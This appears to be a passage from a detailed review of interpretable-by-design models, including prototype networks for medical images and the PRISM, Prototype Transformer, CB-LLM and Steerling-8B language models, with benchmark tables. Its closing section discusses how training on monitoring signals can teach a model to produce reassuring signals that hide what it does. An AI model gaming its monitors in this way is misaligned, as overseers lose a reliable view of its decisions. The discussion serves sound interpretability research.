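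All the nodule tests used nodules from the same collection as the training data. Gallée also trained a version to distinguish normal from abnormal chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.874, against 0.879 for a published black-box model. This shows the design works on another task, but it doesn't test the nodule model at a new hospital. Neither Gallée nor Barnett and colleagues report using their systems in patient care.

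### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Researchers rarely test these explanations on the people who would use them. Elhadri and colleagues attribute this to the cost and effort of recruiting experts. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers that introduced new prototype methods for medical imaging. Only 26 of the methods offered explicit explanations, and only four of those papers tested whether the explanations were faithful.

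*HIVE* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation with nearly 1,000 participants: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, the saliency method GradCAM, and BagNet, which classifies an image from small patches. The explanations made participants trust predictions even when they were wrong, and participants could not use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example in which ProtoTree gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993, out of 1, to patches that may look quite different to a person.

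Davoodi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to how Kim and colleagues questioned participants. People rated vague qualities on fine scales, which tends to give unreliable answers. They also saw the prototypes grouped by class and without similarity scores, which many prototype networks use to combine evidence. These objections are reasonable, and people might have judged the explanations differently if they had seen the scores. But the scores may not have helped them spot errors, because a network can give a high score to a bad match. Hoffmann and colleagues' head prototype, for instance, matched a bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head.

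*ProtoSSL* (2026) applies a version of Davoodi and colleagues' method to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Its network first learns recurring patterns in the signal and only later links them to diagnoses. In a blinded test, seven final-year medical students judged whether each prototype was a good example of its diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched a new recording. They rated the prototypes more favourably than those of a comparison model, SupProto Direct, but they saw only cases that both models had classified correctly. The study therefore shows that the students found explanations of correct predictions convincing, but Kim and colleagues' participants also trusted explanations of wrong ones.

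Gallée describes a more direct test, in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with help from Proto-Caps. For each case, they saw the malignancy prediction alone, with attribute ratings, or with both ratings and prototype pictures. Explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right, but tended to make them less accurate when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, which may partly explain why they found them persuasive.

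Whether such explanations help on average depends on how often the model is right. Let q be the share of cases it gets right, a the gain in the doctors' accuracy on those cases, and b the loss on the rest. The explanations raise overall accuracy if

q × a > (1 − q) × b.

If the model is right 90% of the time, explanations help on average as long as b is less than nine times a. If it is right 70% of the time, b must be less than about 2.3 times a. Explanations that help at the hospital where researchers developed the model could therefore do harm at one where it is less accurate. Even when the average improves, the explanations don't alert the doctor to faulty reasoning, as Rudin and Barnett and colleagues want them to.

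Post-hoc explanations can improve joint accuracy too, as saliency maps did in the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite. To show that prototypes or concepts add something, a study would have to compare them with post-hoc explanations of an equally accurate model.

It would also need more participants than most clinical studies have. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested AICare, a system that shows how a patient's risk changes over time and which measurements matter most, but uses neither prototypes nor concepts. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 10% among eight kidney specialists. If the system had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 62% of the time (p = 0.619). Junior clinicians in particular rated the explanations as useful, but the study was too small to show whether the explanations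 improved their decisions.

Given the radiologists' results, Gallée recommends Proto-Caps mainly for development and testing. In clinical practice, it would alert radiologists only when its output suggests that they have missed a malignant nodule. The volunteers' success in correcting a bird classifier with Proto-RSet is some evidence that prototypes are useful during development, although the volunteers knew what to look for.

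## How have prototypes been built into language models?

The prototype networks described so far classify inputs, mostly images. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that generate text. Its design, PRISM, comes from Harvard and Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B. The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters.

### Why ProtoPNet's final layer is too large

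ProtoPNet's final layer has a weight for every pairing of a prototype with a species, or 400,000 weights for 2,000 prototypes and 200 species. The same layer in a language model would need a weight for every pairing of a prototype with a token. PRISM's largest version has 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the layer would need about 820 million weights, more than half as many as the rest of the model.

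PRISM's prototypes therefore have no vocabulary weights of their own. An ordinary language model ends with a hidden state, z, which is the embedding it uses to predict the next token. An output matrix, W, turns z into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. PRISM rewrites z in terms of prototypes, which all share W:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between z and each of K prototypes. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
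2. It sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the k highest. These are the activations, aᵢ.
3. It multiplies each active prototype, pᵢ, by its activation and adds up the results.
4. It subtracts this sum from z. The remainder is the residual, r.

The logits are then

Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢWpᵢ.

Wpᵢ is a fixed list of scores that shows which tokens a prototype favours. One prototype in the 1.6-billion-parameter model favours "Francisco", "Diego", "Antonio" and "Jose", and is highly active after "The Riverwalk in San".

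Suppose z is (3, 4) and there are three prototypes, (0, 4), (4, 0) and (−2, 0). Their cosine similarities to z are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, and the third is left out because its similarity is negative. Weighted by their similarities, the other two add up to 0.8 × (0, 4) + 0.6 × (4, 0) = (2.4, 3.2), which leaves a residual of (0.6, 0.8). If the output weights for the token "help" are (0.5, 0.5), its logit is 3.5, with 1.6 from the first prototype, 1.2 from the second and 0.7 from the residual.

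The logit would be 3.5 with any other prototypes too, because the residual is whatever the prototypes leave out. The sum therefore always equals Wz, which is what the backbone would produce without a prototype layer, so the layer blocks nothing. Deleting a prototype in ProtoPNet changes the logits, whereas deleting (0, 4) in PRISM lowers the logit for "help" to 1.9 only if the user holds the residual at its old value. If the model recomputed it, the new residual would make up for the deleted prototype and the logit would stay at 3.5.

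PRISM has a weaker form of what Madsen and colleagues call nativeness than ProtoPNet does, because its prototypes influence ordinary predictions only through training. Training shapes the backbone to produce hidden states that a few prototypes can describe. The smaller the residual, the better the prototypes describe those states.

### Four losses and no projection

PRISM trains the backbone and the prototypes together from scratch, minimising a weighted sum of four losses:

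- The prediction loss is the usual cross-entropy for the next token.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared length of the residual, so training tries to make the residual small.
- One clustering loss pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch of text.
- The other clustering loss pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype.

Li and colleagues' 2017 digit classifier used the same two loss terms. Ley and colleagues leave out ProtoPNet's projection step and treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster of contexts instead of a copy of one. They do this because, while a bird patch comes from a photograph of one species, many tokens could follow a stretch of text, and the training data contain only the one that did.

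Ma and colleagues objected to skipping projection because the nearest training example may be far from the prototype. PRISM at least measures this distance. In the larger training runs, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state in a large sample of held-out text was between 0.94 and 1.00. However, one close match doesn't show that the surrounding contexts share anything a reader would recognise.

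Ley and colleagues tested the clustering losses on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The losses raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state from 0.18 to 0.99, while increasing the prediction loss by less than 1%. They also made the prototypes easier to read. In a story about a birthday cake, the most influential prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

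In this small model, the prototypes supplied 94% of the positive contributions to the correct token's logit. Removing them raised the loss by about 8.1 nats (units of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Removing the residual raised it by only 0.64 nats, but that nearly doubled the perplexity, from 3.5 to 6.6, so a reader who ignores the residual misses part of what the model's predictions depend on.

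Adding the prototype layer to an already trained model worked less well. When the original backbone was frozen or nearly frozen, prototypes supplied 60% to 72% of the positive contributions, and the average similarity to the closest hidden state never exceeded 0.47.

### Accuracy against plain models

Ley and colleagues trained each PRISM model alongside a plain model with the same backbone, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The table shows perplexity and the average score on seven multiple-choice tests of reading, science and common sense. A gap in nats is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities.

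| Training text | Parameters | Perplexity, plain | Perplexity, PRISM | Gap in nats | Test average, plain | Test average, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 0.094 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| FineWeb | 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 0.126 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| FineWeb | 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 0.127 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| FineWeb | 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 0.046 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
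| Nemotron | 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 0.144 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

A gap of 0.046 nats means PRISM typically gives the correct token a probability about 5% lower than the plain model does. At 0.144 nats, it is about 13% lower.

The gap appears smaller in the largest FineWeb model, but this could be due to its settings rather than its size. The three smaller models had 8,192 prototypes, with at most 256 active at a time. The largest had 16,384, with at most 32 active, and its clustering losses had half as much weight. Ley and colleagues describe it as a later, stronger run. The model of the same size trained on Nemotron had the largest gap of all.

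On Nemotron, PRISM needed four to five times as much training text to match the perplexity the plain model reached with 10 billion tokens. PRISM's perplexity was 15.59 after 40 billion tokens and 15.26 after 50 billion. There is no plain model trained on 50 billion tokens to compare it with.

The test averages are a less precise measure, because models this small score close to chance on some of the tests. At 760 million parameters, most of the difference comes from a single test of yes-or-no questions, on which PRISM scored 53.2% and the plain model 62.2%.

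The prototype layer requires little extra computing. At the largest model size, it increases the parameter count by 1.7%, and training runs at 97% of the plain model's speed.

### Tracing outputs to training data

PRISM can also show which training text a prediction depends on. It doesn't copy tokens from stored passages as kNN-LM does, and the passages it retrieves serve only to show what a prototype represents. To estimate how much a particular passage mattered, Ley and colleagues use influence functions, which approximate how a prediction would change if a training example counted slightly more. The score is

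(gradient for the prediction)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient for the training example),

where each gradient records how the loss changes as the parameters change, and H is the table of second derivatives.

For an ordinary model, these gradients cover millions or billions of parameters, but PRISM calculates the score for the prototypes alone. Each position in the training text affects only the k prototypes active there, so PRISM can store a short record for every position and reuse it for later queries.

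Inverting H is the difficult part because small errors in H can become large errors in its inverse. Ley and colleagues prove that if the set of active prototypes stays fixed, the second derivatives of the reconstruction and clustering losses split into two parts. One part describes which prototypes tend to be active together, and the other has a separate block for each prototype. Stronger clustering makes the separate blocks dominate, so the program can replace H with a single number per prototype. The proof doesn't cover the prediction loss. In practice, this shortcut kept about 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%.

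On the 124-million-parameter story model, PRISM with stored records was 470 times faster at scoring than EK-FAC, an established method that approximates H for the whole network. Without the records, PRISM was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC. The comparison used five queries.

PRISM's speed is useful only if its rankings are right. They overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, but Ley and colleagues treat EK-FAC as a strong reference rather than as ground truth. The obvious test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence functions for neural networks often predict this poorly. They are much better at predicting how the trained model would shift if the example's weight changed while the model's parameters and other predictions stayed close to their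 current values.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues first applied EK-FAC to influence functions in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They checked it against this narrower target because retraining would have taken too much compute. Agreement with EK-FAC is therefore evidence that PRISM's scores capture some of the same local sensitivity, but it can't show that removing the highest-ranked passages would change a retrained model's output.

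More recent tests show that EK-FAC finds documents that matter but misses many. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. When one document taught each fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, only 45% of its top 50 were right. In a separate test with real facts, retraining the model without the documents EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 30%, and by 46% when Yu and colleagues used their improved version of the method.

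Another limitation is that PRISM's scores only measure influence through the output layer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread evenly across a language model's layers on average, with the middle layers responding to more abstract patterns, and warned that scoring only some layers risks missing important training text. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that retraining would also change the backbone, and leave retraining studies to future work. For now, PRISM is much faster, but its scores cover less than an auditor would probably want to know.

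### Changing behaviour through prototypes

Users can also adjust the prototypes' contributions without retraining the model. Ley and colleagues fitted small corrections to the contributions of active prototypes, using practice questions from four multiple-choice tests. This raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 43.3%, while the same procedure with a sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.3 points. For a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the correction weakened a prototype for colours and strengthened prototypes for electricity and heat, which changed the answer from "white light" to "heat". The plain model received no such correction, so the gain is not evidence that PRISM is more accurate.

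In a larger experiment, Ley and colleagues tried to suppress sexual content. They compared each prototype's top tokens with a list of sexual keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. They then generated 50,000 pairs of texts, with and without suppression, from prompts meant to elicit explicit content. Another language model scored the texts from 0 (little or no sexual content) to 2 (a concrete sexual situation). Suppression lowered the mean score from 0.668 to 0.154, while the average score for writing quality stayed at about 1 out of 2. None of the 555 texts that scored 2 without suppression scored 2 with it.

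This is a large effect, but most of it didn't come from explicit material. Over 32,000 of the original texts scored 1, a category that includes clinical and policy discussion of sexuality, and suppression lowered 83% of them to 0. One of the flagged prototypes favours "woman", "female", "transgender" and "lesbian" as well as "sex". Ley and colleagues say the keyword search caught some general language about gender. A sex education service could find that the model avoided the service's own subject, and the quality score would not show this.

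The procedure also went further than "suppression" suggests. Removing a prototype would subtract its contribution once, but the experiment subtracted it five times, so a prototype that had added 1 to a token's logit now lowered the logit by 4. The experiment also subtracted the contributions of flagged prototypes that were similar to the hidden state but not active. The results therefore show that these directions are useful for steering the model, but they are weaker evidence that the prototypes had produced the sexual content. The steered model was compared only with the unsteered one, so it is unclear whether prototypes work better than simply making the listed words less likely.

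### Prototype Transformer

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, use prototypes for a different purpose, to carry information between tokens. In an ordinary transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Prototype Transformer replaces attention in every layer with 32 channels, each with its own prototype:

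1. A write gate compares each earlier token's embedding with the 32 prototypes and divides the token among the channels, with larger shares going to more similar prototypes.
2. Each channel keeps a weighted average of what it has received. A token's weight shrinks by a factor β with every later token, and each channel learns its own β. If β is 0.5, the weight halves after one token, and if β is 0.99, it halves after about 69.
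3. A read gate compares the current token with the prototypes and mixes the channels' contents accordingly.

The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. Unlike PRISM's prototypes, the channels are a real bottleneck, because information can pass between tokens only through them, apart from a short-range filter in the first two layers. But no loss pulls these prototypes towards real training examples, so a person has to infer what each one represents from the passages that activate it most. The gates show how much of a token goes into each channel, but the channel's content is still a list of unnamed numbers.

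The bottleneck reduces accuracy. After training on a dataset of 250 million tokens, Prototype Transformer reached a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a standard transformer based on LLaMA. Mamba and DeltaNet, whose computation also grows in proportion to text length, reached 26.5 and 31.5. On GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, Prototype Transformer scored 67.6 and the standard transformer 71.6. Prototype Transformer did better when a language model judged pairs of generated texts, but its 46-point rating advantage corresponds to winning only about 57% of comparisons.

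The model had particular trouble with longer texts. In a smaller version, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the standard transformer improved slightly, from 62.7 to 61.9. Doubling the embedding length lowered the smaller version's perplexity at 2,048 tokens to 70.2, which suggests that the channels were too narrow.

Yordanov and colleagues tested whether the channels have clear meanings by asking GPT-5.1 to look for themes in the ten passages that most activated each channel. On average, it scored the main theme 6.5 out of 10 for how clearly it stood apart, compared with 5.0 for the standard transformer's attention heads. But it also found almost four unrelated themes per channel, so a single name would usually describe a channel incompletely.

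Blocking individual channels had uneven effects on the model's predictions. When Yordanov and colleagues blocked a channel they had identified as "female", the probability of "women" fell by 16.6%, from 3.2% to about 2.7%, in the sentence that had activated the channel most. In four other sentences, the probability changed by less than 4%, and in two of them it rose. Yordanov and colleagues also trained the model from three random starting points and found a channel for COVID each time. Blocking it in the first model changed the probability of "COVID" by less than 3% in every sentence they reported. In the third model, blocking it lowered the probability by 22% in one sentence and raised it by 27% in another, so a user who knew only the channel's name could not have predicted whether the probability would rise or fall.

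## How have concept bottlenecks been built into language models?

A concept bottleneck gives a language model named quantities, whereas PRISM's prototypes have no names, so a reader has to infer what each one represents from the tokens it favours. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) converted existing language models into concept bottleneck models, which they call CB-LLMs. Some CB-LLMs classify text, and others generate it.

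To build a classifier, they start from a pretrained model such as RoBERTa and follow five steps:

1. They ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, which gave between 208 and 476 concepts per task.
2. They score how well each concept fits each training text by comparing the embeddings of the two.
3. They set a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
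4. They train the backbone and a concept layer to reproduce these scores.
5. They set negative concept values to zero and fit a weighted sum that computes the class, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

| Task | Plain RoBERTa | CB-LLM without step 3 | CB-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
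| Encyclopaedia entries | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The full CB-LLM came within 0.6 percentage points of the plain network on every task, but only with the third step. Sun and colleagues describe that step as correcting wrong scores, and it probably does correct many, but it also uses each text's correct class to edit the concept labels. If a favourable restaurant review complains about slow service, and ChatGPT listed "slow service" under unfavourable reviews, the step sets that label to zero. The concept layer then learns something closer to "slow service in an unfavourable review", so some of the accuracy may come from leakage that the labels introduce.

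Writing text is harder, because a few hundred concepts can't determine the next word. The CB-LLM for generation therefore has a layer of unnamed values beside the concept layer, and adversarial training is meant to keep information about the concepts out of this unnamed layer. A user can raise or lower a concept's value to change what the model writes. Sun and colleagues report that these models perform as well as ordinary ones, and they built a chatbot that detects toxic requests. But the concepts cover only narrow tasks, and for news they are categories such as sport and business.

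Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, has a much larger set of concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. An earlier model, described in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), had a similar concept module but generated protein sequences.

### How machines chose and labelled the concepts

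A general language model needs concepts for almost any text, and Madsen and colleagues found no suitable list. They built one with a pipeline called Atlas:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 to 256 tokens. A language model from the company Mistral tagged each chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and so on, which produced about 14 million different tags.
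2. They grouped tags with similar embeddings into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that the Mistral model rated as incoherent. The same model named the remaining clusters, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller network on 2.3 million chunks to assign the labels to new text, then ran it on the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 labels. All but 126 describe content, and those 126 cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment. About 38% of the concepts belong to science and 8% to medicine.

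The labels fit the text fairly loosely. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Mistral model gave the smaller network's labels an average rating of 2.94, where 2 means that a concept is only tangentially related to the text and 3 means that it is moderately present. The same model had written the original tags. Its ratings don't seem inflated, since people rated small samples of the tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher, but it could still miss the kinds of mistakes it made when tagging.

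Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest lift, which is a word's frequency in chunks with that concept divided by its overall frequency. Nine people looked at lists for 100 concepts and found a recognisable concept in 55% of their ratings, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated possible names without knowing their source. Machine-generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less.

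This is good evidence that the machine can name a group of related words. It doesn't show that Steerling-8B's internal value for a concept matches the name, because the test used word lists from the training text and not the model.

### How the hidden state is divided

Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning with the one it is most confident about. It is trained to restore tokens hidden behind a mask. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept often spans several words and because the mask gives the model a familiar way to represent a missing word.

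For each position, the backbone produces a hidden state, h, with 4,096 entries. The concept module divides it into three parts:

h = k + u + r.

The known part, k, comes from the 33,732 named concepts. The model multiplies each concept's learned embedding by an activation between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. The unknown part, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual, r, is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position.

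Suppose h is (3, 2). A concept for tenancy law has an activation of 0.9 and an embedding of (2, 0), so it contributes (1.8, 0). An unnamed concept contributes (1, 1.5), which leaves a residual of (0.2, 0.5). If the output weights for the token "lease" are (1, 1), its logit is

1.8 + 2.5 + 0.7 = 5.

As in PRISM, the logit would still be 5 with different concepts, because the residual makes up the difference. The module therefore doesn't block any information when the finished model writes ordinary text. It does affect training, because the program randomly drops out part of the residual (at a rate of 10%, and later 30%), which pushes the model to express more of its hidden state through concepts.

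An earlier version, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), was a stricter bottleneck that passed only the known and unknown parts to the output. The paper reported almost the same accuracy as models without a concept module. But when Madsen and colleagues later removed the residual from a smaller test model, it predicted text clearly worse from the start. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. They therefore kept the residual.

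### The concept, reconstruction and independence losses

Besides the usual loss for predicting hidden tokens, training minimises three others.

The concept loss compares the named activations with the machine's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't identify the tokens that express the concept, so the program computes the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…,

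where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at the hidden tokens in the chunk. With two hidden tokens and activations of 0.5 and 0.2, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The loss is then −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 if the chunk has the label and −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 if it doesn't. A missing label therefore counts as an absent concept, even though the labelling network may simply have overlooked it.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to equal h minus the known part computed from the correct labels. If the unknown part matched this target exactly and the named activations were correct, the residual would be zero.

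The independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating what the known part contains. It is the sum of the squared covariances between each entry of k and each entry of u, where covariance measures how far two entries rise and fall together across the tokens in a batch. Covariance detects only linear relationships, so it can be zero even when, for instance, an entry of u depends on the square of an entry of k.

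Madsen and colleagues also try to limit leakage by replacing the known part with the one the correct labels would give, as independent training does in Koh and colleagues' models. They do this all the time at the start of pretraining and half the time later on. In the smaller test model, when they phased out the replacement completely during pretraining, the tokens that each concept makes more likely matched the concept's name much less well (about 2.6 out of 5, against 3.7).

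After training, the concept loss was 0.002, but a low loss is easy to achieve when each chunk has so few concepts. In a held-out test, the labelling network assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept this average probability would score about 0.0023. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model's release, reports a more informative result, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text.

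### What the exact attribution covers

Madsen and colleagues call the division of a logit into concept contributions exact, but as in other additive bottlenecks, this holds only for the last step. The sum can show that the tenancy concept added 1.8 to the logit for "lease", but not why 32 layers of an ordinary transformer gave that concept an activation of 0.9. It also does not show how the model reached a legal conclusion or solved an equation, because that computation happens in the backbone before the concept module receives the hidden state.

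For the earlier steps, Steerling-8B relies on a post-hoc method called integrated gradients. To estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered, the program moves gradually from the mask's embedding to the word's and adds up the effect on the logit along the way. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is more reliable here than in ordinary models because masks appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training. That justifies starting from the mask, but the steps in between use mixtures of the two embeddings, which never appeared in training.

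The model can also list training chunks that resemble its output. A second network translates the model's hidden states into the embedding space of the labelling network, and a search finds the closest of the 11 billion stored chunks. Madsen and colleagues present this as a measure of similarity and don't claim that the chunks caused the output, whereas PRISM is meant to estimate influence.

### How much the named concepts explain

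Madsen and colleagues report a concept contribution of 0.876 for the finished base model. They compute it as

(|known| + |unknown|) ÷ (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|),

where each term is that part's contribution to the logit, and they average the result over many predictions. In the "lease" example, it is 4.3 ÷ 5 = 0.86.

This figure counts unnamed concepts as explained. The named concept in the example supplies only 1.8 of the 5, or 36%. A user could try to interpret an unnamed concept from the tokens it favours, as with a PRISM prototype, but the 0.876 does not measure how much of a prediction the named concepts account for. That share is the relevant measure of what Madsen and colleagues call coverage, at least for a user who has only the names to rely on.

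Using absolute values can also understate the residual's influence. If the known part adds 4 to the logit, the unknown part subtracts 3 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, even though the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2.

Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model only slightly affected its results on several benchmarks. This suggests that the model does not rely mainly on the residual, but the test left the unnamed concepts in place. Removing those too would show how well the model performs with named concepts alone, and would probably lower its scores much more.

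### What went wrong in pretraining

Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. It left the model with four problems.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter to 29.8%, when guessing gives 25%. Madsen and colleagues trace this fall to the masking schedule, which raised the typical share of hidden tokens from 20% to 80%, so most of the text was hidden for much of the full run. In the smaller test model, this schedule had looked slightly better than a constant mix.

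The known and unknown parts also became entangled. The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of the run, then rose sharply. By then the masking was heavy, and the model was relying more on its own predicted concepts and less on the correct labels. This entanglement makes the explanation less reliable, because removing a named concept may leave some of the same information in the unknown part.

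The model was weak at mathematics and programming as well, because the corpus contained little of either.

Finally, steering didn't work well on the model. Steering adds a concept's direction to the hidden states to push the text towards that concept. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strong the push. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 concepts and had the Mistral model score each text from 0 to 2 for both how strongly it expressed the concept and its quality. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better result overall.

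### Repairs in mid-training

Madsen and colleagues trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code and an even spread of masking levels. They added a loss term that discourages overlap between the residual and the known part, and gradually stopped supplying the correct concepts.

They also trained the model to respond to steering. In four short phases, they added a concept's direction at tokens that express the concept. One loss rewarded the model for activating the concept at those tokens, and another rewarded it for giving more probability to words with a high lift for that concept.

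| | After pretraining | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.8% | 46.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.0% | 44.4% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 48.4% | 52.3% |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.4% | 11.0% |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 |
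| Match between concept names and favoured tokens (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 |
| Steering, concept score (0–2) | 1.072 | 1.247 |
| Steering, text quality (0–2) | 0.972 | 1.064 |

The repairs restored the model's knowledge and greatly improved its mathematics, but did less for the concepts. The independence loss fell by 19% but remained far above its level early in pretraining. When Madsen and colleagues later trained the model to follow instructions, the loss rose to 2.863, higher than before the repairs. Steering improved on both scores, and their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, rose from 1.020 to 1.148. This was slightly below the 1.156 that prompting had already reached with the pretrained model. The steering scores are averages, so they don't show how many of the rarer concepts now respond to steering.

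### Comparison with other models

Madsen and colleagues compared the base model with six others of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column leaves out GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

| Model | Average | MMLU | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
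| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Training Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Madsen and colleagues say the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, but also that the models Steerling-8B beats had comparable budgets. They conclude that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the other models on average, which is roughly right, but the average includes two older, weaker models. Steerling-8B is 8.4 points behind LLaMA 3 and 15.7 behind OLMo 2.

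Its lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where mid-training had raised its score by 30 points. LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek both average higher on the other six tests, so the lead probably reflects the choice of training data more than the architecture. The instruction-following version compares less well, averaging 33.6 on a different set of six tests, against 27.9 for LLaMA 2, 37.4 for DeepSeek and 55.4 for LLaMA 3.

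None of these comparisons isolates how much the concept module reduces performance. LLaDA is also a diffusion model, but besides having no concept module, it differs from Steerling-8B in its data, compute and attention pattern. Measuring the reduction would require a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same backbone, data and training but no concept module, and Guide Labs has not reported one. It has made matched comparisons only at smaller sizes, in a study of how the reduction changes with scale.

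### Does training on labels only make a model look interpretable?

A short post about the release on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to the concept loss as an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to monitor it. Such training can teach the model to produce reassuring signals without changing what it does. The post warns that Steerling-8B might appear interpretable even if the concepts it displays have no causal effect on its decisions.

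The exact sum doesn't resolve this objection. The labels describe what a text is about, so a model can match them by recognising the topic, regardless of how it predicts the next word. The residual always makes up the difference, so replacing every concept embedding in the finished model with random numbers would leave its ordinary predictions unchanged. The warning about monitoring seems less pressing here, since a model gains little by hiding that a text is about tenancy law. It would matter more if developers used labels such as "deception" and penalised the model for activating them.

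The developers say that changing the concepts changes the text. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a test of steering with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the text quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. In one example, the unsteered model continued a neutral prompt about things to do before starting as a guide to installing software. Adding a concept for tenancy law turned the continuation towards that subject. *Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) proposes finding the concepts behind a harmful output and then suppressing them.

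These results show that the concept directions can influence the text in ways that fit their names, but they are weaker evidence that the same concepts produced the text before anyone intervened. Researchers can also steer ordinary models by adding directions to their hidden states, as Madsen and colleagues point out. Steering adds the direction in the backbone, so its effect passes through later layers that the exact sum doesn't describe. The suppression method in the technical report also directly lowers the logits of words that the concept makes more likely, which would make those words rarer whether or not the concept had caused the model to produce them. Mid-training also partly rewarded the model for responding well to steering.

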